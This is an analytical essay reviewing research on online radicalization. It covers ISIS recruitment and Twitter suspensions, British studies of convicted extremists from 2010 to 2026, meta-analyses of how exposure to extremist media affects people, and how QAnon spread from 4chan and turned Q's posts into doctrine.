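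None of the coached American plots killed anyone except, in some cases, the attackers. Emanuel Lutchman's three accomplices in Rochester, New York, were all working for the FBI. A coach helping a former national guardsman in Virginia unknowingly introduced him to an FBI informant. A few of the European plots did kill people, including an 85-year-old priest in northern France, but in several of the deadlier cases it is uncertain whether remote instruction contributed anything important. Coaches could not judge a recruit's competence over the phone or tell converts from informants. Alex's friends also had trouble telling the two apart, and mistook her for a spy.

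### Many followers, few recruits

Mitts cites an estimate that about 30,000 foreign fighters traveled to Syria and Iraq to join ISIS between 2011 and 2016. The *New York Times* reported that nearly 4,000 Westerners had gone to join jihadist groups there by January 2015, at least 100 of them American. The roughly 15,000 activist accounts that Mitts tracked had a much larger audience, about 1.6 million followers worldwide. Of the 175,015 activists and followers she located in France, Britain, Germany and Belgium, only 854, or about one in 200, were activists.

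These numbers show that ISIS's public posts reached far more people than ever joined the group, even if only a small part of the audience was open to persuasion. They do not give a conversion rate, because following an ISIS account was no sign of agreement. Followers included curious citizens and people trying to argue with the group. The count of fighters also starts in 2011, before most of the Twitter activity, and some fighters may never have followed any account.

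Many of those who did join had personal ties to others involved, like the earlier foreign fighters in Iraq whose records Tucker analyzed. Such ties are hard to count reliably for the ISIS years, because prosecutors need tweets as evidence and have less reason to record who first brought up Syria in person. Amin, whose story sounds like a purely online conversion, persuaded a friend to go to Syria. Mohammed Khan of Chicago was leaving with two younger siblings when agents arrested him at the airport in October 2014. Even Alex, who knew no Muslims in person, told her cousin, who began to think about converting too.

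Recruits also came in clusters. MPR News reported that ISIS had particular success with young Somali-Americans from Minnesota. If online material did most of the persuading, recruits would be spread about as widely as sympathizers with phones. Those in Minneapolis saw much the same feeds as sympathizers in cities that produced no recruits. Even some of the online contact there was between people from the same area. Mohamed Abdullahi Hassan, a recruiter known as Miski, had left Minnesota to fight in Somalia in 2009. He later advised Abdi Nur, who was from the same part of Minneapolis and had reached Syria, to stay close to other fighters from home.

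Clusters of recruits are hard to explain if radicalization involves only a lone user and a screen. The internet may still have been important, because friends can watch the same videos together, and the first of them to be convinced may have found the videos alone. Neighbors may also share a grievance that makes them receptive to the same message. Winter, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Extremism*, conclude from the literature that radicalization "rarely, if ever, happens uniquely online", and therefore avoid the term "online radicalization".

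### Hostility in the neighborhood

Mitts tested whether local hostility toward Muslims makes people more receptive to ISIS. She suspected that such hostility isolates people and makes ISIS's offer of a community more attractive. ISIS seems to have hoped for something similar, since its magazine *Dabiq* listed separating Muslims from the West as one of its goals.

From December 2015 to January 2017, she followed lists of accounts that anti-ISIS hackers published to get the accounts suspended from Twitter. She recorded each account and its followers before the account disappeared. Few users revealed where they were, so she predicted their locations from those of their online friends, who tend to live nearby. Human coders labeled a sample of tweets in English, Arabic, French and German, and a program trained on those labels classified the rest. She measured local hostility by the vote share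 of far-right, anti-Muslim parties.

Where the far-right vote share was one percentage point higher, users had a 6% higher probability of being flagged as ISIS affiliates and a 5% higher probability of being among the top 1% of posters of radical content. Flagged users were rare, so if the 6% is a proportional increase, it means a rise from about 49 to about 52 in every 10,000 users. Across the whole sample, one more percentage point of far-right vote was associated with up to 10,000 more pro-ISIS tweets. The same pattern held for posting around terrorist attacks, propaganda releases and anti-Muslim protests.

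Mitts did not show that hostility caused the posting. Visible ISIS supporters could instead drive their neighbors toward the far right, or some other feature of these places could produce both. In Britain, where she had the data, the link held after she controlled for the local share of Muslims, Arabs, Pakistanis, Bangladeshis and people born abroad. She measured how users' neighbors voted, but not whether any particular user had suffered abuse.

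The sample also limits what the findings mean. Everyone in it either was an activist or already followed one, so the study does not explain what first drew people to ISIS, and it does not cover why a few of them turn to violence. More than 99% were followers, who looked much like ordinary Twitter users, and a tweet about health services under ISIS could count toward the measure of support. Even with those limits, the findings count against the idea that the propaganda worked by itself, because people who could all see the same material responded differently, and their responses varied with where they lived.

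### What removing accounts did

Twitter suspended ISIS's official accounts in the summer of 2014 and began removing supporters in large numbers that September. Critics called this pointless because the users came back under new names. Berger and Morgan could compare the network in the autumn with new data from February 2015, but not with the network before the suspensions, which began just as they were starting their work. They also warn that the two sets of data do not match perfectly.

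| Average per account | Autumn 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets per day | 15.5 | 18.8 |
| Retweets received from within the network | 19.4 | 11.3 |
| Mentions of other network accounts sent* | 11.9 | 40.3 |
| Mentions received from within the network* | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Followers* | 725 | 1,408 |

*Accounts with fewer than 20,000 followers; mentions exclude replies.

Supporters were posting more and getting fewer responses. They used many of the mentions to tell one another about replacements for suspended accounts, so the tripling of mentions suggests that they were rebuilding their network with effort that might have gone into recruiting. The network had also shrunk. Berger and Morgan had found about 49,000 other accounts from 454 starting accounts in the autumn, but found about 27,000 from 550 in February. They thought the minimum number of supporting accounts might have fallen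 to 30,000, although monitoring later in 2015 still put it at around 40,000.

Twitter achieved this by removing fairly few established accounts. Only 678 of the 20,000, or 3.4%, were gone by January, but they had twice as many followers as the rest and about nine times as many retweets. Twitter probably suspended many more new accounts as soon as returning users opened them. Mitts cites Twitter's announcement that it had suspended about 125,000 ISIS accounts.

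Berger and Morgan worried about the remaining supporters, who followed one another more and outsiders less, which may help explain the rise in their follower counts. A newcomer who still managed to join them would meet fewer people who disagreed and might radicalize faster. Users who came back from suspension often followed fewer accounts than before and dropped the ones unrelated to ISIS. Berger and Morgan had no evidence on whether anyone's views hardened, so faster radicalization remains a possible harm to weigh against the measured loss of reach.

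The suspensions also did little to protect Alex, who talked to ISIS supporters from the autumn of 2014 to the spring of 2015, while Twitter was shrinking their network. Fewer people were likely to come across ISIS by accident, but someone who went looking could still find it. Once Alex had found it, her recruiters moved her to email and Skype.

Some Islamic State recruiters moved their contacts to encrypted apps, including Telegram, a messaging service that also offers public channels. In November 2015, Telegram announced that it had closed 78 channels related to Islamic State but had left private chats alone. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said that the right to privacy mattered more than the fear of terrorism. In November 2019, Telegram and Europol, the European Union's police agency, carried out a much larger removal, after which supporters tried to regroup on smaller services.

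ISIS therefore depended on a few companies to reach strangers, because only a few ran services where millions of people already spent their time. A decision by one of them could cut the group off from much of its audience within months. ISIS hardly needed these companies to keep talking to someone it had already found, since any app that both of them could install would do. Removals are therefore more useful against broadcasting than against grooming, and most useful before a conversation has begun.

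## What the records of convicted extremists show, 2010 to 2026

Alex and Roshonara Choudhry left unusually full accounts of themselves, but two cases cannot show how often people radicalize alone at a screen. Researchers have tried to find out from court and prison files on convicted extremists. *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) used risk assessments of 490 people, nearly everyone whom the prison and probation service of England and Wales had assessed after an extremist conviction between October 2010 and December 2021.

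Psychologists and probation officers wrote the assessments. They had access to restricted information and, in 81% of cases, interviewed the offender. They rated each person on 22 factors and gave overall ratings for engagement (how committed the person had been to the cause at the time of the offense), intent (how ready to offend for it) and capability (how able to do serious harm). Kenyon and colleagues focused on the 437 people who held extremist views before prison and whose route to those views was reasonably clear. Of these, 72% were Islamists and 18% belonged to the extreme right. Their average age was 29, and about nine in ten were men.

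Kenyon and colleagues judged that 108 of them had radicalized mainly online, 125 mainly offline and 204 through both.

| Year of sentence | Radicalized at least partly online | Most common route |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2007 | 8% | Mainly offline |
| 2007–09 | 41% | Mainly offline |
| 2010–12 | 43% | Mainly offline |
| 2013–15 | 79% | Both |
| 2016–18 | 84% | Both |
| 2019–21 | 92% | Mainly online |

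The general public was also spending more time online in these years. British adults reported 12 hours of internet use a week in 2007 and more than 28 by April 2020. Among offenders over 25, the share with some online influence rose from 40% in 2007–09 to 94% in 2019–21, slightly more than among younger offenders. In 2007–09, 83% of extreme-right offenders already showed some online influence, compared with 39% of Islamists. Animal rights activists continued to radicalize each other in person.

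Kenyon and colleagues suspect that lockdowns helped make the online route the most common one in 2019–21. But few of these offenders could have radicalized in lockdown. Courts sentenced only 64 offenders in that period, 42 of them before March 2020. If an arrest, investigation and trial take at least six months, no more than 11 could have offended after the first lockdown began. Eleven offenders out of 64 could still have changed which route was most common, so the long rise in online influence is a safer finding than the online route's move into first place.

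The assessments mention YouTube in 115 cases, Facebook in 90, Twitter in 66 and Telegram in 65. Only four offenders had used anonymous imageboards such as 4chan, and only 11 had used the dark web, despite their more sinister reputation. Online games seemed relevant for 31.

### Less committed and less able to act

The offenders who had radicalized mainly online got the lowest ratings for engagement, intent and capability. Those who had radicalized both online and offline got the highest ratings for engagement and intent, and those who had radicalized mainly offline got the highest for capability. The three groups' offences were consistent with these ratings.

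| | Mainly online | Both | Mainly offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of offenders | 108 | 204 | 125 |
| Violent offense, carried out or planned | 16% | 32% | 51% |
| Offended only online | 57% | 22% | 6% |
| No offline ties to other extremists | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Attackers who completed their plot | 3 of 17 | 14 of 65 | 32 of 55 |
| Later convicted of another terrorism offense* | 3% | 10% | 2% |

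*Among 351 offenders, some of whom were still in prison and had little chance to reoffend.

The police or security services stopped every failed plot by someone who had radicalized mainly online. These attackers were also the most likely to announce their intentions on the internet. Hamid and Ariza, whom Kenyon and colleagues cite, similarly found that among 439 jihadist attackers in eight Western countries, those who had radicalized offline were three times as likely to complete an attack as those who had radicalized online, and 18 times as lethal.

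Some of the contrast follows from how the study measured things. One of the three factors in the capability rating is access to networks, funding and equipment, and a person who has never met another extremist will almost automatically score low on it. Some of the offline attackers also planned attacks that are much easier to complete than a bombing. About 15% planned an unarmed assault and 13% planned vandalism, while none of the 17 online attackers planned either. If we assume that all of those easier plots succeeded and exclude them, the offline attackers still completed about 17 of the remaining 40, or 43%, against 18% for the online attackers. The difference is probably real, but the online group is so small that a couple of different outcomes would narrow it a good deal.

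Kenyon and colleagues suggest that the overall threat may be starting to diminish, since the least dangerous route is now the most common. But a change in proportions doesn't show that the threat has fallen. If courts convict more people for sharing documents, the average offender becomes less dangerous even if the number of dangerous offenders stays the same.

The researchers also write in The Conversation article *Terrorist recruitment now happens mainly online which makes offenders easier to catch* that online radicalization is "not overly effective at permanently immersing people in an extremist mindset". But the ratings describe commitment at the time of the offense, and nobody asked these people years later what they believed. The low rate of new terrorism convictions is some evidence that few of them kept acting on their beliefs, but the rate was just as low in the offline group.

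### Mental health and neurodivergence

The assessors reported a mental health problem, a form of neurodivergence such as autism, or a personality disorder in 143 of the 437 offenders, about a third. Autism, depression and personality disorders were the most common. The assessors considered such a condition strongly present in 42% of those who radicalized mainly online, compared with 13% of those who radicalized both online and offline and 7% of those who radicalized mainly offline.

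This is no reason to think that any of these conditions causes extremism. About half of the online group showed no sign of one, and roughly one in six adults in England has a common mental disorder without becoming an extremist. Other prisoners are a fairer comparison than the general public, because rates are generally higher in prisons than outside, as *The Internet and Radicalisation Pathways* (Kenyon, 2023) points out.

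The conditions may have more to do with where people radicalize than with whether they do. An autistic man who finds face-to-face company exhausting may prefer to talk to most of his friends in writing, whatever the subject. Depression often goes with isolation, and isolated people have few offline contacts, extremist or otherwise.

People in the online group were also more likely to have been through an upheaval such as a bereavement, a move or the loss of a job, and assessors rated them more susceptible to indoctrination than the offline group. The susceptibility rating is hard to interpret because assessors already knew that these people had picked up extremist beliefs online, and may have inferred the susceptibility from that.

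### Who gets into the files

Kenyon and colleagues put an offender in the online group if the assessment described online contact with extremists and mentioned no offline contact. They therefore took the lack of any mention as evidence that there was no offline contact, though the assessments ranged from four to 146 pages. Offenders have reason to keep quiet about friends the police haven't found, and newspapers had missed an offline influence of this kind in RAND's study. Kenyon and colleagues also acknowledge that recent assessments pay more attention to the internet, so some of the rise may come from changes in what assessors recorded.

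The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 also extended the law on possessing terrorist material to people who only view certain material online. Of the 108 people in the online group, 60 had been caught for spreading or possessing terrorist material, or for closely related offenses such as encouraging terrorism. Prosecuting more of these offenses raises the online share of convictions even if nobody radicalizes differently. It also adds to the online group people whom the police reached early, some of whom would never have attacked anyone. The files leave out extremists who died in their attacks and those who escaped arrest.

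Most importantly, the study has no comparison group of non-offenders, so it can show that online offenders differ from offline ones but not how much the internet raised anyone's risk. The base-rate problem applies here because nearly all the offenders sentenced in 2019–21 had some online influence, but nearly all law-abiding people their age were online too.

### The dispute over "online" and "offline"

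Other researchers who work with offender records think it is a mistake to divide radicalization into online and offline. Paul Gill and colleagues studied the online behavior of convicted British terrorists and concluded, in a passage Whittaker quotes, that "plotters regularly engage in activities in both domains".

Whittaker reached the same view in a doctoral thesis on 201 people involved in Islamic State terrorism in the United States between 2012 and 2018. Over 90% had used the internet, and almost 80% had communicated directly with other supporters online. But at least 167 had also been active offline, and those who talked to fellow supporters online tended to talk to them in person too. Only 17 had first entered the movement through the internet. Whittaker found five who might have radicalized online alone, several of them socially isolated. He relied on court documents, journalism and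 other secondary sources, and like Kenyon and colleagues, he had no base rates for ordinary people.

Whittaker also thinks that much of what extremists do cannot sensibly be classed as either online or offline. A group of friends in Minneapolis and St. Paul who hoped to join ISIS spent hours watching a YouTube channel together, and sat in a circle passing their devices around to share propaganda. Baugut and Neumann interviewed 44 convicted and former Islamists from Germany and Austria, and heard of people at mosques recommending videos to watch later and of viewers discussing videos face to face with friends and preachers. Whittaker concludes that "online radicalization" is a redundant concept. He suspects that some forms of online communication differ more from one another than from talking face to face.

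Kenyon replies that the British figures for 2019–21 contradict the claim that most people radicalize both online and offline. But the two datasets largely agree about the years they share. Between 2013 and 2018, when the Americans in Whittaker's study were being drawn to ISIS, radicalizing in both settings was also the most common route in Britain. The disagreement is about later years and rests on 64 people. It also depends on definitions, since Whittaker was looking for people with no offline involvement, whereas the British category requires only that online influences were the main ones. The Conversation's article blurs this distinction when it describes online radicalization as happening "without any offline interactions at all", since 15% of the online group had offline ties to other extremists around the time of the offense.

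Whittaker is right that the label explains little, and in most terrorism cases it is more useful to study the friends who watched the videos together than the videos. The division is still useful for studying what online influence can do without in-person contact. That requires cases of people who had no extremists around them, and the British files suggest that there are now more such people. Most of them still communicated with other people online, so their cases are evidence about remote human contact and recorded material, which is not quite the same as evidence about software.

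### What exposure does

Other studies are not limited to convicts. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) combined 4 experiments and 49 observational studies found in searches up to August 2020. It defined cognitive radicalization as supporting or justifying violence for a cause, or being willing to use it, and behavioral radicalization as taking part in it.

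In the experiments, researchers showed people material that might radicalize them and compared their attitudes with those of people who had not seen it. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of extremism to about the 53rd. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.19, which includes zero. For people high in trait aggression, the estimate was 0.13 standard deviations.

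The observational studies measured the correlation between people's media habits and their radicalization, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

| Habit | Correlation with extremist attitudes | Correlation with extremist acts |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | – |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active exposure to radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |

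A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in exposure account for about 6% of the variation in attitudes. Wolfowicz and colleagues call this small compared with other known risk factors for attitudes, but the correlations with behavior are relatively large by the standards of that field.

On the experiments' scale, 0.24 is roughly half a standard deviation, about six times the experimental effect. Self-selection could produce this gap, because people who already favor violence look for violent material. Repetition could also produce it, because the experiments tested a single exposure and a habit may last for years. Most of the observational studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether the attitude or the exposure came first. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the evidence as low quality.

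An earlier review, *Exposure to Extremist Online Content Could Lead to Violent Radicalization*, found only 11 usable studies among 5,182 and tentatively concluded that people who actively seek out violent material are at higher risk of political violence than passive viewers. The newer estimates for acts are also slightly higher for active seeking (0.28) than for passive viewing (0.23), but their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

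Following the same people over time would give better evidence, but it is slow and expensive. *Radicalization and the internet*, a 2026 review of 382 publications from 2000 to 2025, found only 34 longitudinal studies. Half of the publications had appeared since 2021, so lack of interest doesn't explain the shortage. The review concludes that short-term exposure rarely radicalizes anyone by itself. Its effects depend on what the person already thinks and on traits such as authoritarianism, aggression and the need to feel significant. Media literacy and trust in democracy seem to protect people.

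The review describes the internet as a catalyst of radicalization, not its root cause. This was already the consensus in 2017, when Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai called the internet a "facilitator and catalyser" in a passage that Whittaker quotes. The metaphor can mislead because a chemical catalyst speeds up a reaction that could happen without it, which suggests that the same people would have radicalized anyway, only later. That may be true of someone whose brother and best friend are already in the movement. But a lonely man in a town with no extremists might never have radicalized without the internet. If so, his radicalization counts fully as the internet's influence, even if loneliness or a grievance was the root cause.

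### Teenagers and the speed of radicalization

In October 2024 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that 13% of the people MI5 was investigating for terrorism in Britain were under 18, a threefold increase in three years. MI5 has since investigated a 13-year-old, according to Tell MAMA's *MI5 investigated 13-year-old over extreme right-wing beliefs* (2026). McCallum said the most marked trend of the past year was a rise in cases where extreme anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances turn into terrorist intent.

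Official totals can change for reasons unrelated to radicalization. British police made 3,867 terrorism arrests in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before, according to Home Office data in Novara Media's *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026). The government had banned Palestine Action, a protest group, and 94% of the arrests were linked to the ban. There were about 230 other arrests, almost the same as the previous year's total.

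MI5's percentage depends on whom it investigates. It can rise because teachers report more pupils, because teenagers post where investigators can see them, or because there are fewer adult cases. The figure does show that the service now deals with more children, and a ban on one group does not explain the earlier rise in teenage suspects. A generation that spends so much time online has probably changed somewhat, but finding out whether more children hold extremist views would require repeated surveys of teenagers, or a count of serious plots by minors that uses the same definition every year.

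The evidence that people radicalize faster than they used to is weaker. RAND could not tell in 2013 whether the internet sped up the process, and *Radicalization and the internet* reports only "some evidence" of shorter timelines. Earlier arrests alone would shorten the timelines. If police used to arrest a man when he bought chemicals and now arrest him when he downloads a manual, the time from his first extremist video to his arrest gets shorter even if he radicalizes at the same pace. Younger suspects have the same effect, because a 13-year-old cannot have spent ten years radicalizing. A fair test would measure the time between the same two events, such as first contact with the movement and first attempt to join it, in people of the same age.

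## How QAnon worked, 2017 to 2020

The ISIS supporters who befriended Alex spent thousands of hours on one woman. QAnon reached far more people without such recruiters. Its followers read short, cryptic posts signed "Q", interpreted them together, and shared their interpretations with people who had never visited the site where Q posted. This made QAnon a participatory movement, one whose followers produced much of its doctrine.

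### From 4chan to Reddit and YouTube

Q first posted on 4chan, an imageboard where anonymous users post text and pictures in threads that the site soon deletes. On October 28, 2017, a user on its politics board, /pol/, wrote that the authorities would arrest Hillary Clinton on the morning of Monday, October 30. Some accounts attribute this prediction to Q, but according to Bellingcat's *The Making of QAnon* (2021), another user made it and Q only replied. Q's first two posts, or "drops", falsely claimed that the authorities were preparing to arrest Clinton and then that she was already in detention.

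Over the next weeks Q posed as a government insider and claimed that Trump and a few military intelligence officers would soon arrest the whole satanic cabal in an event called the Storm. Q said tribunals would execute its members or imprison them for life. The name came from Trump, who had spoken of "the calm before the storm" at a dinner with military commanders on October 5. When someone asked what he meant, he answered "you'll see", according to the Mapping Militants Project's profile *QAnon* (2022).

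Little of this was new to /pol/. In the year before Q appeared, its users made at least 45,027 mentions of Pizzagate, the theory that leading Democrats abused children and used restaurants as a front. They were also used to people posing as insiders with secrets, which they called LARPing, after live action role-playing. Fans of one supposed insider were already waiting for "The Event", which would begin with a shutdown of the banks and end in televised mass arrests. Q probably had little influence on the beliefs of this first audience, because it told people who already wanted to see Clinton in Guantanamo Bay that she was about to go there.

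Most LARPs died out within a few posts, but Q had help. Two 4chan moderators, Paul Furber and Coleman Rogers, contacted Tracy Diaz, a minor YouTuber who had promoted Pizzagate. She presented the drops to her viewers as a puzzle on November 3, six days after the first one. The three then opened a Reddit forum, CBTS_Stream (for "Calm Before the Storm"), which soon had 20,000 followers. By mid-December, QAnon explainer videos had almost 200,000 views. InfoWars, a far-right conspiracy outlet, invited Rogers and Furber to speak, and one of its editors urged viewers to help "research" the clues.

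For *The Gospel According to Q* (2021), Papasavva, Aliapoulios and colleagues collected 1.3 million Reddit comments, nearly all from forums devoted to QAnon. More than 90% came from two forums, CBTS_Stream and its successor, both of which Reddit banned in 2018. Only a handful of users spread the links to websites that collected Q's drops.

The move off 4chan also changed what newcomers saw. On /pol/ the drops appeared among racist slang and constant jeering, and many users dismissed Q as a LARPer from the start. The explainers and collection sites left all of that out. *The Birth of QAnon*, by the internet research group OILab, describes this as laundering the theory of its more disreputable associations. Leaving it out also hid the skeptics, so someone who found Q through YouTube might never see anyone mock a drop.

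Q left 4chan at the end of November 2017 for 8chan, a similar site with even less moderation. When 8chan went offline in August 2019, Q stopped posting until the site returned in November as 8kun. The drops ended on December 8, 2020, apart from a brief return in June 2022. Papasavva and colleagues count 4,949 drops that at least five of six collection sites accept as genuine, an average of more than four a day.

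### How a drop became doctrine

OILab studied 764 threads from the first month. A /pol/ thread closes after about 300 posts, which a busy discussion could reach in an hour. Someone then had to start a new thread and copy whatever seemed worth keeping into its opening post. Users called this person a "baker", because "bread" was their pun on "thread". With hundreds of posts an hour, the baker's selection largely determined what later readers knew about.

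Bakers even helped create the idea of Q as a single author. On November 1, the opening post of a thread collected several unsigned posts and attributed them to a "Q Clearance Patriot". Q did not use a tripcode, a signature that the site generates from a password, until November 9. Followers had to judge mostly by style which of the earliest anonymous posts belonged together.

Alice Marwick and William Partin, then at the University of North Carolina, use "baker" more broadly, for anyone who researched the drops. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *QAnon shows that the age of alternative facts will not end with Trump* (2020), they trace how drop 432, posted on December 22, 2017, became doctrine. The drop concerned a missile, which Q spelled "missle", and followers immediately asked why. One suggested that it meant "Miss Lee", a reporter whom North Korea had captured in 2009 and Bill Clinton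 had brought home. Another thought that someone had taken over a missile in flight.

Others looked for evidence. They checked "splash" and "fox three" in a glossary of Air Force jargon, searched flight-tracking sites and aviation incident logs, and compared a photograph of a supposed missile launch with Google Maps to work out where it had happened. They also rejected an article from *Vice* as too left-wing and considered one blogger too much of a conspiracy theorist to cite.

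An interpretation could then become accepted in several ways. Q might return to the thread and approve it, as Q did with the Air Force glossary. Whoever maintained the thread might list it among the "notables", a short digest that people read instead of thousands of posts. Or a follower might turn it into a video, an e-book or a collage of screenshots joined by red arrows. These "proofs" spread easily on social media, where viewers could not tell how many people in the thread had disagreed.

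"Rogue Missile Attack Intercepted", the proof built on drop 432, combined six drops from 2017 and 2018 to argue that somebody had fired a missile at Air Force One in June 2018 and that the attack had failed at the last second. Drop 432 was six months old by then. Followers now read it as a prediction and took that as a reason to trust Q about everything else.

With so many drops, such coincidences were almost certain. If each drop has a one in a thousand chance of matching something in a given day's news, a follower with a thousand drops can expect an average of one match a day. Some early proofs needed even less luck. Q gained credibility by predicting that a Trump tweet on Small Business Saturday would contain a certain word ("business", according to Mapping Militants).

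Followers handled failure in much the same way. Clinton was still free on October 30, and Q's first drops attracted so little notice that nobody on 4chan rediscovered them until November 11. By then, the Saudi government had begun arresting princes and businessmen, on November 4. A follower proposed that Q had meant these arrests all along and had mentioned Clinton as misdirection. Q replied in drop 72, "Very smart, Anon. Disinformation is real. Distractions are necessary." OILab found that followers also cited a November 2 drop, which had asked vague questions about the Middle East, twelve times as evidence of Q's foresight.

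A follower had explained away the failed prediction, and Q only had to agree. The exchange also gave followers a general excuse, which became the slogan "disinformation is necessary". They could now take a correct prediction as a sign of Q's inside knowledge and a wrong one as a trick to deceive the cabal. They could also use the slogan to dismiss any part of the theory they found hard to believe.

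### Populist expertise

Marwick and Partin disagree with news coverage that often described QAnon followers as gullible people who had given up on reason. They watched 20 QAnon groups on Facebook, with between 276 and 22,186 members, and followed the imageboards, videos and databases. Hendrix (2022), in *Anti-Democratic "Participation"*, quotes their finding that bakers were "fastidious in their citational approach". Bakers told one another to cite sources and think critically, much as a media literacy teacher would. Marwick and Partin call the result "populist expertise", a body of knowledge with its own experts and standards, which QAnon followers prefer to that of journalists and scientists.

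In *The Construction of Alternative Facts* (2020), Marwick and Partin argue that many conspiracy communities mainly try to create doubt, whereas QAnon research was meant to produce certainty. Followers could then use its conclusions as premises for new claims. In 2020 they accused Wayfair, an online furniture shop, of selling trafficked children by listing them as overpriced cabinets. Outsiders found this absurd, but it was a fairly small step for someone who thought it was already proven that a global network sold children and communicated in code.

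The argument is convincing about the bakers' method, but it may give them too much credit. They checked whether a phrase was Air Force jargon and whether a photograph matched a coastline. But they seem to have had no way to conclude that Q was a fraud, because they read even false predictions as part of the plan. Careful work on details can make a mistaken premise feel better supported than it is.

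Most followers did not do this work either. Papasavva and colleagues cite a study of 800,000 QAnon tweets from 2018, in which most users shared material but created none. They also note that most followers read the drops on collection sites rather than on the imageboards. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) identifies 29 such sites, one of which has translations into eight other languages, and 196 sites for QAnon news and research. Marwick and Partin observed people active enough to join research groups. Many other followers may have believed the bakers much as people believe a newspaper.

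### A game, a congregation and a business

Reed Berkowitz designs alternate reality games, in which players follow clues planted in the real world. In one of his early games, players had to find an easy clue in a basement. Three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow that pointed at a blank wall. The players took this for the puzzle, picked up crowbars and were ready to tear into the wall when the staff stopped them. In *QAnon resembles the games I design*, Berkowitz (2021) calls this apophenia, the perception of a meaningful pattern where there is none. He argues that in QAnon "apophenia is the point", whereas designers of his kind of game try to prevent it because it leads players away from the story.

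Q told followers that members of the cabal identify themselves through symbols such as owls and horned skulls. Anyone who looks through pictures of rock stars will find some. The symbols are really in the pictures, and the followers find them for themselves. Followers also searched for codes in a tweet by James Comey, the former FBI director, and concluded that an attack was coming at a charter school's fundraising festival in California. They called the school and the FBI, and the organizers canceled the event because they feared believers would turn up to guard it.

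Berkowitz's account explains why the work was fun and why it never ran out, but he bases it on his experience with players, not on research on QAnon followers. Another game designer makes a similar comparison in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* and says he is no expert on the movement. The comparison also suggests more planning than the record shows. A game has a designer who knows the solution, but Q mostly recycled what /pol/ already believed and accepted good ideas from followers. Papasavva and colleagues ran the drops through software that rates a text's coherence, and 99% scored as more incoherent than not. Vague drops would produce the effect Berkowitz describes whether or not anyone intended it.

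Other explanations concern what people got from QAnon besides the puzzle. Bakers praised each other's work and wrote guides for beginners, so someone with a strange theory about a misspelling could find friends who took it seriously. Marwick told Hendrix that QAnon was deeply tied to evangelical Protestantism and shared its language of good, evil and apocalypse. Marwick and Partin's *Constructing Alternative Facts* links the close reading of drops to habits from Bible study. People with those habits would not have found it odd to search a short, obscure text for its bearing on the news.

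Money gave promoters a reason to continue. By 2018 Diaz lived entirely on contributions from her audience. Rogers and his wife, Christina Urso, asked for donations on a YouTube channel that discussed QAnon around the clock and had 46,000 subscribers by that August. *No Calm in The Storm* found 23 websites that sold merchandise, produced entertainment or profited in some other way. However, Furber, one of the earliest promoters, did not ask for donations. Income helps explain why there was so much material and why its makers had little incentive to say publicly that Q was wrong, but it doesn't explain why anybody believed them.

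These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. The evidence for community and expertise comes from watching active members. The evidence on money covers promoters, and the game comparison is an analogy.

### Whether "research" convinces people more than being told

Berkowitz thinks people hold a conclusion more firmly if they reach it themselves: "when you 'figure it out yourself,' you own it". If he is right, the command to do your own research was one of the most effective parts of QAnon. Psychologists have studied a similar process, self-persuasion, in which people come up with their own arguments for a position. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, gives three reasons why self-persuasion may work better than ordinary persuasion. People are less critical of their own thoughts than of other people's, they do not feel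 pushed, and they choose the arguments they find most convincing.

In a field experiment, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues gave some people reasons for following a rule and asked others to think of their own (*Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, 2020). Both methods raised compliance, but only those who thought of their own reasons came to see the rule as more important than a control group did.

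Other experiments have found limits to self-persuasion that matter for QAnon. According to *Train to sustain*, a trial of a vitality training program, people can be persuaded more by one or two arguments of their own than by ten from others, but this advantage shrinks when they have to come up with many, as QAnon's bakers did for years. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* reports that self-persuasion works better on people who feel in control, which suits a movement that told its followers to think for themselves. It also reports that researchers still do not know what makes the technique work.

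The thrill of discovery may itself make a claim seem truer. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which 3,000 people worked on anagrams while reading general claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed". Participants rated a claim as truer if they solved the anagram and had an "aha" moment. A second experiment with 1,564 people showed that the insight had to come at the same time as the claim. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* showed that insights can also be wrong. Experimenters primed people with a theme and then gave them anagrams that resembled words on that theme. Many felt a flash of insight at the wrong answer. Q's lists of leading questions could have worked similarly, by giving followers a theme before they looked at the news.

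Experiments disagree about whether searching online makes people less likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found across five experiments that people who searched online to check a false story could end up believing it more. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people who watched misleading videos trusted them less after searching the internet. The results of a search probably matter more than the act of searching, and someone who looked up an obscure phrase from a Q drop may well have found mostly pages by believers.

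Researchers have tested parts of Berkowitz's claim using rules, anagrams and news stories, but they have not directly tested what it says about QAnon. Judging a statement truer while solving an anagram is very different from still believing in QAnon after none of the promised arrests has happened. A direct test would give some people a ready-made conspiracy theory, lead others to it through clues, and check months later which group was more likely to still believe it. QAnon followers' own research was also less independent than it felt to them, because Q chose the questions and other followers screened the answers.

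### Yoga, wellness and "Save the Children"

QAnon also spread among people who had no interest in imageboards or Republican politics. Conner (2023), in *QAnon, authoritarianism, and conspiracy within American alternative spiritual spaces*, found three unexpected entry points: yoga and wellness groups, neo-shamanic circles, and psychics and numerologists. A team began monitoring about 100 influencers in 2019, and the study covers 1,000 hours of content, along with 4,104 saved images and 122 saved videos. The abstract attributes all 1,000 hours to QAnon influencers, but according to the description of the method, the total includes podcasts by critics and journalists.

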